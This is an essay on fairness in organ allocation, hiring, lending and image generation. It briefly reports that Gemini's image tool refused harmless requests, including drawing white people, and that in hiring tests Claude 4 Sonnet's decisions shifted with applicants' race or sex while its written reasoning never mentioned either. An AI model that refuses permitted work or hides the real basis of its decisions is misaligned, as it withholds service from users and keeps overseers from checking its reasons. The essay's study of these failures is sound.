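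NHSBT had made smaller changes before the review. In May 2023, for example, it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. But PSC Support says that other changes the advisers had agreed on were still not made after more than five years. It wants the centres to keep choosing recipients for the livers outside the scheme until a new system has proved fair. That discretion has let doctors help patients whom the score ranks low, but it also brings back the dependence on local judgement that the national scheme was meant to reduce.

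### Putting the priorities into rules

In American organ allocation, the built-in priorities differ by organ. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 127 articles on the subject in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. The liver score, MELD, ranks patients by their risk of dying soon and disregards how long they would live after a transplant. For the best fifth of donated kidneys, the system favours patients who are likely to live longest after a transplant. The lung score in use at the time of the review was a weighted average of urgency and survival after the transplant.

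Dale and colleagues call these standards inconsistent and want a more uniform approach. Differences that nobody has explained are hard to justify, but some of the variation has a good reason. Dialysis can keep many people with kidney failure alive for years, while no comparable machine replaces a failing liver, so passing over an urgent liver patient is more likely to be fatal. Michael Walzer argued that different goods may call for different principles, and this could apply even to two organs.

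MELD also shows that adding a personal characteristic to a score can correct an error. The score relies partly on creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. Women tend to have less muscle and therefore less creatinine, so the score underestimated how ill they were. The version introduced in 2023 gives women 1.33 extra points, and early studies estimated that it would prevent at least 20 deaths on the waiting list each year. Leaving sex out of the formula would have preserved the unfairness, and removing age from the British score could also preserve unfairness, depending on which of that score's predictions are wrong.

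Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, proposes a rule that seeks the greatest benefit but protects people close to death. One patient wins outright only if the model is at least 95% confident that he would benefit more than each of the others. For patients *i* and *j*, with predicted benefits μ and uncertainties (standard deviations) σ, that confidence is

P(*i* benefits more than *j*) = Φ[(μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)]

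where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose that the model predicts 4.2 years for one patient and 3.8 for another, each with an uncertainty of half a year. The confidence is then only 71%, so the rule treats them as tied. It next looks for patients with at least a 30% risk of dying within 90 days and chooses among them, using a cautious estimate of benefit. If nobody is in such danger, the patient with the highest cautious estimate gets the organ.

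Lin tested the rule on 2,000 simulated groups of ten patients drawn from American records. During the first five years after a transplant, recipients chosen by the rule lived about three months longer than those chosen by MELD. When Lin lowered the threshold to protect more people, the gain shrank. A committee could use such results to see how much survival after transplant it gives up by protecting the sickest patients.

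Lin calls this protection "non-negotiable", but a patient who ranks first outright on benefit can still go ahead of someone close to death. Lin's simulation also measured how long patients survived after the transplant, but not how long each would have lived without one. The utility rule in NHSBT's simulation chose recipients on the same basis and produced fewer patient-years overall than the need rule. Lin's three-month gain is therefore not evidence that patients as a whole would live longer. The five-year limit also leaves out the later decades of survival, as it does in the TBS.

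### Asking people for the weights

Any rule that combines several aims needs weights or thresholds that someone has to choose. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get them from the people concerned. Earlier methods often had people choose which of two patients should receive an organ. With the new method, people compare two sets of results for the whole system, on measures such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant, ease of transport and equity, and say which they would prefer. A computer then searches for the allocation policy that comes closest to those preferences.

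Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Take only two aims, fewer deaths on the list, with weight *w*, and longer survival after a transplant, with weight 1 − *w*. One set of results scores 0.8 on the first aim and 0.6 on the second, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. Anyone who prefers the set with fewer deaths on the list must have

0.8*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) > 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* is greater than 0.5. A single answer has halved the range, and the next question can divide what remains. With all the aims in play, the method needed about 40 questions per person.

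Zilberstein and colleagues combined the participants' weights to judge the current American system for allocating hearts. It achieved 66% of the value possible for a planner who knew about every donor and patient in advance, while their own policy achieved 95%. These percentages depend on the weights, so they measure how well a policy serves the elicited preferences, not whether those preferences are right. Less contestably, the new policy did better than the current one on nearly every aim taken separately, so to that extent people with quite different weights could agree that it was an improvement.

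Asking about results has an advantage over asking about patients, because someone who would always choose a young patient over an old one might be shocked by how many older people would die under that policy. But the method assumes that values add up, so that each extra unit of an aim is worth the same however much of it there already is. Zilberstein and colleagues give a practical reason for this assumption. They proved that without it, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of aims.

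### The hesitation behind a weight

People's moral thinking is often less orderly than this assumption requires. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices. Ten used thresholds or other rules that simple addition can't represent. For example, a patient's age might matter only past a certain point. Four changed their minds during the interview. Six were unsure of their answers, and some of them said more information about the patients could change their decision.

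A model fitted to these people's choices would give each of them exact weights, even though the interviews show that some had no precise view. It would not show which weights a person was sure of, or which she would have changed after more thought. A sample of 20 people is too small to establish how common such hesitation is, and none of them was choosing for a real patient.

Zilberstein and colleagues invited participants to explain their choices in their own words and gave the explanations to language models. None predicted people's choices better than the simple weights did. This suggests that adding up the aims may be accurate enough for system-wide results, even if it misdescribes how people think about individual patients.

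The problem remains even when predictions are accurate. Participants can answer that two sets of results are about equal, and the method takes this to mean that the two have the same value, within a small margin of error. Someone who thinks they are on a par, in Ruth Chang's sense, would give the same answer but mean that the two are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. A follow-up question that slightly improves one option could help distinguish these meanings. If the person still can't choose, the method should record a range of weights instead of one. Averaging across people also hides disagreement. If half the participants put nearly all the weight on preventing deaths and the other half on later survival, the average would weight the two about equally, which no participant did.

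Replacing the participants with a chatbot would probably make this worse. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reports a comparison in which AI chatbots chose kidney recipients faster and more confidently than doctors did, but with less nuance. Speed matters little when setting a policy that may last for years, and confidence is useful only when the question has a clear answer. Of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and under substantial human oversight.

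### Children and adult hearts

Public pressure can also change how patients are ranked. On 2 December 2026 NHSBT announced that, from the following week, it would offer suitable hearts from adult donors to urgently ill children before adults. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), children had previously ranked behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over. Urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. Children's doctors and patients' families had campaigned against the rule, and members of Parliament raised it in debates on a health bill in late November. NHSBT expects the change to increase heart transplants for children by a third.

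The old rule was hard to defend by most of the standards for allocating livers. It produced unequal waits and put the youngest patients at the back of the queue. The campaigners could show this without a new statistical model, but they needed figures on waiting times and people willing to publicise them.

Pressure of this kind also has an obvious weakness, because sick children attract sympathy easily, while a group with an equally good claim but less appeal might campaign for years without success. The adults who will now wait longer are harder to identify, since nobody can say which of them would have received a particular heart, but the new rule leaves them worse off even if it is the right one.

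NHSBT's liver policy already gave children priority where possible. When a donated liver is suitable for splitting and a child can use the smaller part, surgeons must split it, even if an adult further down the list needs the whole organ. An adult can usually still receive the larger part. A heart cannot be split, so giving an adult heart to a child leaves one fewer for adults.

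## Hiring and lending: equal treatment or repair of past injustice

Employers and lenders find it harder to leave the past out of their decisions than doctors do when ranking liver patients. Doctors can rank patients without deciding who is to blame for their illness, but old injustices helped to produce the exam results, work histories and savings by which employers and lenders judge people. Designers of programs that screen job applicants or price loans can ignore this history, correct for some of its effects, or try to repair the damage.

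### Three ideas of equal opportunity

Under *formal equality of opportunity*, anyone may apply and the employer picks the applicant with the best relevant qualifications, regardless of how they gained them. The philosopher Bernard Williams showed that this can still leave people from less advantaged families with little chance. He imagined a society that gives all its rewards to warriors and selects them through an open contest, which the warriors' children nearly always win because they are better fed and better trained. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) retells the story and adds an algorithm that uses the contest results to pick the people most likely to fight well, and even an accurate algorithm keeps choosing warriors' children.

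Under John Rawls's stronger principle of *fair equality of opportunity*, people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Luck egalitarians go further because they want to correct inequalities that come from unchosen circumstances, which include native talent.

Suppose Daniel and Maya apply for a junior programming job, and a model scores them on a coding test. Suppose also that researchers somehow know that worse schools lowered Maya's score by 5 points relative to Daniel's, and that a difference in natural aptitude lowered it by another 6.

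| Standard | What the model corrects for | Daniel | Maya | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal equality | Nothing | 84 | 76 | Daniel |
| Fair equality (Rawls) | Schooling | 84 | 81 | Daniel |
| Luck egalitarianism | Schooling and aptitude | 84 | 87 | Maya |

With a larger penalty for bad schools, Maya would win on Rawls's standard too. But Rawls would rather have improved the schools than told one firm to add five points. A luck egalitarian might also prefer to compensate Maya with money if Daniel would do the job better.

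No real data set contains the two corrections. As Jain and colleagues point out, hard work, talent and upbringing are mixed together in everything an employer can measure. The economist John Roemer suggested comparing people instead with others from similar circumstances. If Daniel beats 60% of applicants from schools like his and Maya beats 90% of applicants from schools like hers, she has probably done more with the opportunities she had. Somebody still has to decide which circumstances count, and dividing applicants into narrower groups can change who ranks higher.

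Fairness in lending is complicated because a loan can hurt the person who gets it. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) break a lender's choice into six questions of value, including how much each decision benefits or harms the applicant and how much profit the lender should give up for fairness. Suppose a bank gains 10 when a borrower repays and loses 40 when she defaults, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. If the borrower gains 30 from owning a home and loses 90 when the bank repossesses it, she breaks even at 75%. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend to people with a 70% chance of repaying would leave both worse off on average. Help with the deposit would shrink the loan, which might raise their chance of repaying to 85% and leave both better off.

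### What repair would cost in mortgage lending

*Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022) calculates the cost of such help for Black Americans. The paper argues that a lending model can pass the usual fairness tests and still be unjust, because it doesn't account for how an applicant's lack of wealth arose. In 2019 the median white American had a net worth of $184,000 and the median Black American $23,000.

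In their first study, So and colleagues looked for one cause in federal housing policy. In the late 1930s, the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation graded city neighbourhoods from A to D by lending risk, and gave a D to those where Black people and other minorities lived. The Federal Housing Administration refused to insure mortgages there, a practice known as redlining. The researchers matched D-grade neighbourhoods with better-graded ones nearby and followed both through census data up to 2016. Homes in the D-grade areas were worth less throughout. People who bought there in the 1940s and held the house for ten years did 16% to 20% worse on the investment than buyers in the matched neighbourhoods. That gap closed after Congress outlawed redlining in 1968, then reopened after the foreclosure crisis of 2008. Matching cannot rule out unrecorded differences between the neighbourhoods, and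 historians dispute how far lenders relied on these particular maps. The study therefore supports the claim that segregated neighbourhoods built less wealth more strongly than the claim that the grades caused this.

The second study used the public record of American mortgage applications for 2020. The researchers trained a model to predict who would get a loan at a prime (low-risk) interest rate, leaving out race and sex, as lenders usually must. For each Black applicant the model turned down, they searched for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. They considered only a smaller loan relative to the value of the house or smaller debt payments relative to income, because a public programme could pay for either. If an applicant wants $85,000 for a $100,000 house and the model would accept a loan of 80%, covering the difference would cost $5,000.

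For conventional loans, the model refused 41,830 Black applicants. Money could have reversed 39,028 of those refusals, at a cost of $891 million for deposits plus $3.6 million a month for debt relief. Applicants who needed help with a deposit needed $41,256 on average, and dividing the $891 million by this figure suggests there were about 21,600 of them. Loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration require a deposit of only 3.5%, so the obstacle for those loans was debt. Reversing 45,055 of the 52,973 refusals would have cost $26 million a month.

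So and colleagues then tested a real programme in Evanston, a city near Chicago, which offers $25,000 for housing to Black residents who lived there in the decades before the 1968 law, or whose ancestors did. In the surrounding county, that sum would have reversed only 27% of refusals for conventional loans. It would have reversed 67% of refusals for the insured loans if applicants spent it on two years of debt payments, although their debts might continue after the money ran out.

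The data had no credit scores, so some applicants whom the money appears to help would probably still have been refused. The estimate also covers only people who applied in one year, and a generous programme would attract more. A city council could use the estimate to check whether a promised sum would achieve its stated purpose. In *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, So and D'Ignazio (2023) later compared designs for special lending programmes. They estimated that nationwide programmes with eligibility based on race would be two to three times as effective as the existing kinds at closing the racial gap in housing wealth.

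The sociologist Jenny Davis, who coined the term "algorithmic reparation" with Apryl Williams and Michael Yang in 2021, offers a broader theory. In *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis criticises what she calls algorithmic idealism, the belief that good enough data and mathematics will reveal a meritocracy hidden in society. Since no such meritocracy exists, she says, designers should use race, sex and class to direct redress, and should be ready to conclude that an algorithm is the wrong tool. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) extend the case to law, health care and education. Part of the argument is that bias persists after years of research on fairness, but this is weak evidence, because bias might have been worse without the research and many firms never applied it. The stronger part is that equal error rates do nothing about unequal savings, a point that So and colleagues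 quantify.

### Objections to repair

A white applicant who lacks the same $41,000 may ask why the programme helps his neighbour and not him, when neither has done anything to deserve more. Defenders answer that reparation pays a debt, just as a court orders compensation for a stolen car without asking whether the victim is the neediest or most deserving person in town. This argument holds only if the recipient has a claim arising from the wrong, and it is stronger for loans than for jobs. Taxpayers share the cost of a deposit, so each pays a little, but when a model adds points to Maya's score, Daniel loses a particular job even though he took no part in redlining.

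Who should pay is a separate problem, since many of today's lenders did not exist in 1940. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) would have an institution correct only for identifiable past bias that can be traced to it. This limits how much the institution can take from others, but Ho and Xiang accept that many untraceable wrongs would go without a remedy. Redlining, at least, can be traced to the federal government, which is a reason to use public money. Washington State, where racial covenants once barred Black buyers from many houses, charges a fee for recording property documents and spends the money on help with deposits. In Urban Technology's *Access to Housing and Technology that Repairs*, So explains that a study of the covenants provided the argument for such a statewide law. He also objects to pricing loans by risk at all, because people left with small deposits by past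 injustice then pay more interest.

Race is an imprecise guide to who suffered. The national estimate by So and colleagues includes a Black doctor who arrived from Nigeria last year and leaves out a poor white family from a D-grade street. Evanston's residence rule is more precise, but it requires records that some families have lost. So and D'Ignazio's comparison doesn't settle which test to use, because a programme aimed at one group will do more to narrow that group's gap. If the goal is to help everyone who is too poor to buy a home, a wealth test fits better.

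### Identical CVs with different names

Long before language models, researchers measured discrimination by sending employers pairs of applications that differed only in the name. In one American experiment with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers can test software the same way, but those results are less uniform.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of matching profiles for real entry-level jobs and decided whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the later models significantly favoured White names or men. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini,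 from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then began to remove it. That may be right, but they tested only one model from before the change and did not examine developers' training methods.

The gaps can grow when the task is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they gave models a simple hiring task and told them not to discriminate. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite the same warnings, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. In 63 cases where changing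 only the race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, neither appeared in its written reasoning, so an employer who read the explanations would not have noticed the bias.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports the same pattern outside the United States. In a Japanese setting, five models gave women higher average scores than identically qualified men, though the effect was small, and for one model it was not statistically significant.

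Asking a model about salary can produce the opposite result. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions a higher average, by 1% to 2.8%, or about $500 to $1,400 on a $50,000 salary. Part of the gap came from wording, since the researchers had described men with adjectives such as "decisive" and women with ones such as "empathetic". When they used the same wording for both, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one acting as a senior expert. An employer could therefore use a model that recommends slightly more women for interview and then suggests paying them less.

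Averages across race or gender can also hide how a model treats a particular subgroup. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a GPT model scored Black and white women higher than white men, but Black men lower than white men. Comparing two names also cannot show whether a model raised one score or lowered the other, so *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included CVs with no name. Compared with those CVs, one version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower whenever the name suggested any race, while a version of Claude scored well-qualified candidates higher.

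### Whether a tilt towards the disadvantaged is a fault

Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unfair, because a screener should treat applicants equally whatever their race or sex. That is plainly correct under formal equality of opportunity. Someone who favours repair could respond that Black applicants still get fewer replies from employers because of human prejudice, so a small advantage from software helps offset this. One could also argue from merit that if employers have discriminated against Black applicants for years, a Black candidate with the same CV as a white one has probably overcome more to get it and may be more able.

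Under the argument from merit, employers would judge individuals by a statistic about their race, which anti-discrimination law exists largely to prevent. The argument from repair is stronger, but it doesn't fit what these models do. Nobody chose the size of the advantage or traced it to a past wrong. It depends on details such as whether the prompt names the company, and it doesn't appear in the model's stated reasons. Evanston's programme, by contrast, has published rules and a fixed sum, so someone can consistently support it and want the models' accidental advantage removed.

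Karvonen and Marks removed most of it by editing the models' internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about White people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that stands for race. Then, as the model read a CV, they moved each activation *v* to the halfway point along that direction:

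*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *u* is the direction, scaled to length one, and *b* is the halfway point. They did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1, while scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by up to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, which employers who rent a model usually don't have. It also commits its user to equal treatment, because the model can't use race to compensate for racism.

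### The law chooses between ideals

American law contains both ideals. It forbids *disparate treatment*, in which an employer treats people differently because of race or sex. It also restricts *disparate impact*, in which a rule looks neutral but excludes one group more than another. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company demanded high-school diplomas for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. Regulators use a rule of thumb that an employer is at risk when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass a screening test, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. The employer can still defend the test by showing that it is a business necessity.

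The effects of names in the CV experiments would rarely break the four-fifths rule, because a gap of two percentage points in selection rates takes the ratio below four-fifths only when fewer than about one applicant in ten gets through. The effects look more like disparate treatment, but those cases usually depend on intent, and nobody intended the models to behave this way. Disparate impact doesn't require intent, so it matters especially for software.

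In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that the doctrine violates equal treatment by requiring policies that rebalance outcomes by race. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) quotes the order's claim that the doctrine all but forces businesses to "engage in racial balancing". An employer who fears the four-fifths rule might quietly adjust scores until the numbers match. But the power company could have complied by dropping the diploma requirement, which would have been fairer on the merit standard too. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, objects that the order also pushes agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift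 settlements already won.

An order cannot repeal a statute, and private lawsuits continue. Gao and colleagues report that most of America's largest companies use Workday's screening software, and that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

Credit law has changed more. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, removed disparate impact from its rules, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) notes that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. It weakens lenders' reason to look for what *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes as models that perform about as well as existing ones with less disparate impact. The same rule restricts special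 lending programmes of the kind that So and D'Ignazio modelled. The consumer lawyers at NCLC say it practically ends them for profit-making lenders. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the law. Public grants such as Evanston's are not loans, but they can also be challenged in court. Judicial Watch, a conservative group, sued the city in 2024 for choosing recipients by race.

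Colorado tried to combine the ideals. Its 2024 AI law required developers and users of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. But it exempted systems used solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Companies complained about the burden, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June. The National Association of Realtors points out that Trump's April 2025 order directed the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact.

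The European Union bans indirect discrimination, its name for disparate impact, and allows limited measures in favour of disadvantaged groups. In 1995 its Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man. Two years later it accepted a similar rule from another German state that let the employer consider the man's individual circumstances. A program that broke every tie in favour of women would resemble the Bremen rule. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment and credit-scoring systems as high-risk, so their makers must manage and document the risks. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had delayed those duties until December 2027 for these systems.

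### India's reserved places

India's constitution lets the government reserve jobs for disadvantaged groups, which American law mostly forbids. The central government reserves 15% of the posts it fills by open competition for Scheduled Castes, the official name for the Dalit communities whom others once treated as "untouchable". It reserves 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for other disadvantaged classes and 10% for poorer people outside those groups. Candidates compete within each category, so a screening program would have to take caste into account to be lawful. In 1992 the Supreme Court addressed one objection to group categories by ruling that better-off members of the other disadvantaged classes should not benefit. Private employers are largely exempt from these quotas.

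In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) draw on 36 interviews and a study of how Indian institutions use AI to explain why American fairness methods transfer badly to India. The usual American categories leave out caste, and religion divides people differently in India. The data are also less reliable, because many poor people are not online and family members often share a phone, so one "user" may be several people. The researchers argue that correcting a model for Indian categories could still be superficial if the people it harms have no way to challenge it.

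Global AI products have often failed even to treat castes equally. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer in 76% of 105 sentences that asked it to pick a caste, such as one about who cleans sewers. That test measures associations, not hiring decisions, but the same report describes a case closer to hiring. When Dhiraj Singha, a Dalit sociologist, asked ChatGPT to polish his English in a fellowship application, it changed his surname to Sharma, a name associated with privileged castes.

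### Many standards instead of one

If people cannot agree on what equal opportunity requires, perhaps no single answer should control everyone's chances. Jain and colleagues develop this idea from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's work on *bottlenecks*, the narrow places people must pass through to reach many of life's opportunities. A bottleneck is severe when it affects many people and opportunities and when those who fail to get through are almost completely shut out. In Williams's warrior society, training every child equally would make the contest fair, but a gifted musician would still have no future. Jain and colleagues conclude that a severe bottleneck can be wrong even where each decision is justified, and they call for *algorithmic pluralism*, in which no set of algorithms severely limits access to opportunity.

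When every employer uses the same hiring model, the same applicants can be rejected everywhere. Suppose ten firms each accept 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If all ten use the same model and the same cut-off, the chance is 70%. Each firm still accepts 30% and may pass every fairness test, so no firm can detect the problem from its own records. Jain and colleagues therefore want the American employment regulator to collect data across firms on who is rejected everywhere. They cite a report that over 60% of America's hundred largest companies use the same CV-screening service.

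Using different suppliers would not necessarily help. The later models that Gao and colleagues tested came from eight companies, and none clearly favoured White names or men. Jain and colleagues anticipate this, since they value variety in algorithms, criteria, procedures and decision-makers only as a means to variety in who actually gets opportunities. A single algorithm could be enough if it turned away a different 1% of people each year.

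They suggest some randomness where firms do share a model. Suppose each firm has 30 places for the same 100 applicants, and the model can confidently accept 10 and reject 40 but cannot tell the other 50 apart. A strict ranking gives the remaining 20 places to the same 20 people at every firm. If each firm instead holds its own lottery for those places, all 50 have a 40% chance at every firm, and only a 0.6% chance of being rejected by ten firms in a row. The firms lose nothing, since the ranking among those 50 was guesswork. The lottery does not help the 40 applicants the model confidently rejects, and they need employers who use other criteria. The model may be confident for a bad reason, such as treating years spent caring for a child as a sign of poor work.

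Variety also has drawbacks. Ten firms with ten different prejudices would spread rejections among more people without treating anyone justly, which is why Jain and colleagues still require each system to be legitimate. Ten systems are also harder to check than one. When a single supplier serves most employers, a correction like Karvonen and Marks's, or a mistake, could reach nearly every applicant at once.

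## Image generators and political neutrality: the world as it is or as it should be

An image generator, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, doesn't deny anyone a job the way a biased hiring model does, but its makers still have to decide what mix of people it should draw. Someone who types "a nurse" hasn't said whether the nurse is a man or a woman, and the program must draw somebody. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, call such requests underspecified and note that they rarely have one correct answer. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but no later event will show whether the nurse should have been a man or a woman.

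### A hundred pictures of a nurse

About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women, according to recent household surveys by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Suppose an American company's image generator draws a hundred nurses.

| Target | Women | Men | Value behind it | A likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual workforce | 87 | 13 | Accuracy | It repeats the idea that nursing is women's work |
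| National population | 51 | 49 | Inclusion | It shows nearly four times the real share of men |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | Equal standing | It hides who does most of the work |
| Whatever the user specifies | Any | Any | User choice | Most users specify nothing |

The population and equal-shares targets are nearly the same for sex because there are about as many women as men, but they differ for race. About 14% of Americans are Black, so the population target gives about 14 Black nurses in a hundred, while equal shares among four racial groups gives 25. With five groups it gives 20, so somebody has to decide how many groups to count before setting an equal-shares target.

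Accuracy also depends on who is counted. Women are about a tenth of chief executives at America's 500 largest companies, but roughly three in ten in the household survey, which includes small firms. A generator that matched either figure would be accurate for the group that figure covers. If its users live all over the world, its developers also have to choose whether to use American figures at all.

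A target also describes a set of pictures, but most users see only a few. If the generator draws four nurses at a time and aims to match the actual workforce, which is 87% women, all four will be women 57% of the time (0.87⁴). If it aims for equal shares of women and men, this happens 6% of the time. A user can't tell much from one batch, so checking a company's target takes hundreds of pictures.

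An image generator isn't necessarily accurate without adjustment. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) asked a version of Stable Diffusion, a freely available generator, for headshots of people in 30 occupations. They sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale of six skin types from lightest to darkest. The two darkest types made up less than 2% of the pictures for high-status occupations such as judge and surgeon, but over 48% for low-status ones such as janitor and farm worker. This gap probably exaggerates the real difference. Even the prompt "a smiling person" produced light-skinned faces more than 80% of the time.

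Measures of diversity can have a target built in as well. Hao and colleagues, who worked at Google Research, proposed scoring a set of pictures by its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of pictures that show group *i*. With logarithms to base 2, 87 women and 13 men score 0.56, and an even split scores 1, the maximum for two groups. A company could set a minimum score, they suggest, and have the generator try again whenever a batch falls below it. A minimum of 0.6 would reject a perfectly accurate set of nurses. The formula contains no opinion about nursing, but it rewards equal shares over every other target.

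### The Gemini episode

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create images of people, using a model called Imagen 2. Three weeks later Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) to explain what had gone wrong. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid faults seen in earlier generators, such as violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google also wanted it to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world. Raghavan reasoned that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

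The pictures that caused the outcry included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). People were also angry that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke". According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the images spread widely that week, Google paused the drawing of people on Thursday 22 February, and Raghavan published his explanation the next day. Google began to bring the feature back that August with a newer model.

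Raghavan gave two causes. The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had gradually become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to draw any group. His account of how the pictures came about is believable, but it leaves out what mix of people Google was aiming for. "A range" could mean the population of the world, equal shares, or just more than one kind of person.

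Most of the outcry was about behavior that is wrong under all four targets. A request for German soldiers of 1943 already specifies most of what the picture should show. People who favor equal shares don't want them applied to Nazis, and putting Black faces on soldiers of a racist regime insults people whom that regime persecuted. Refusing to draw a white family while agreeing to draw a Black one violates both equal standing and user choice. Raghavan accepted that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

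The error is easy to make, however, because the word "Viking" doesn't mention race. A rule that adds variety whenever a request leaves race out will vary the race of Vikings just as it does for footballers. The program also has to account for the fact that a time and place can determine the race of the people shown. Refusals are easier to catch. Hao and colleagues had already proposed comparing how often a generator fails on a plain request, such as "people at church", with how often it fails when the request names a group, such as "Asian people at church". Running that test for every group, including white people, would expose unequal refusals.

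Even after fixing both faults, Google would still have to decide whom to show when a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog. Many of its critics thought any deliberate variety was political, while Google thought a worldwide product needed it. Historical evidence can't settle that dispute, because the request isn't about history.

### Harm without a lost job

The disputes over welfare checks, livers, jobs and loans concerned distributive fairness, or who gets goods, burdens and opportunities. The nurse pictures concern representational fairness, or how people and groups are depicted and regarded. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, argues that ideas about equal distribution can't explain why representational fairness matters. If a program labels a photograph of a Black man as an animal, he may lose no money or opportunity. Insulting every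 group equally often would not help either. For Kong, the wrong is treating some people as inferior to others, which a society of equals would not do.

*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) describes several forms of representational harm. A single image can be demeaning. Harm can also come from a pattern across many images, as when searches show women smiling and men leading. A generator can also leave a group out, or depict it with the clothes and customs of a larger one. Researchers often respond by trying to make the images more accurate, using surveys or the judgements of people from the group. Engelmann and Susser think accuracy is the wrong test.

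Accurate pictures can do harm. When the scholar Safiya Noble studied image searches in the early 2010s, "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. The results roughly matched American hospitals, but they arguably helped keep women in the lower-status role. Accuracy also requires someone with the authority to say what a group is really like, and members often disagree about who that should be. A culture may also have no stable character to depict, because people migrate, marry across groups and argue about their traditions. Any official portrait of it therefore reflects some members' view over others'.

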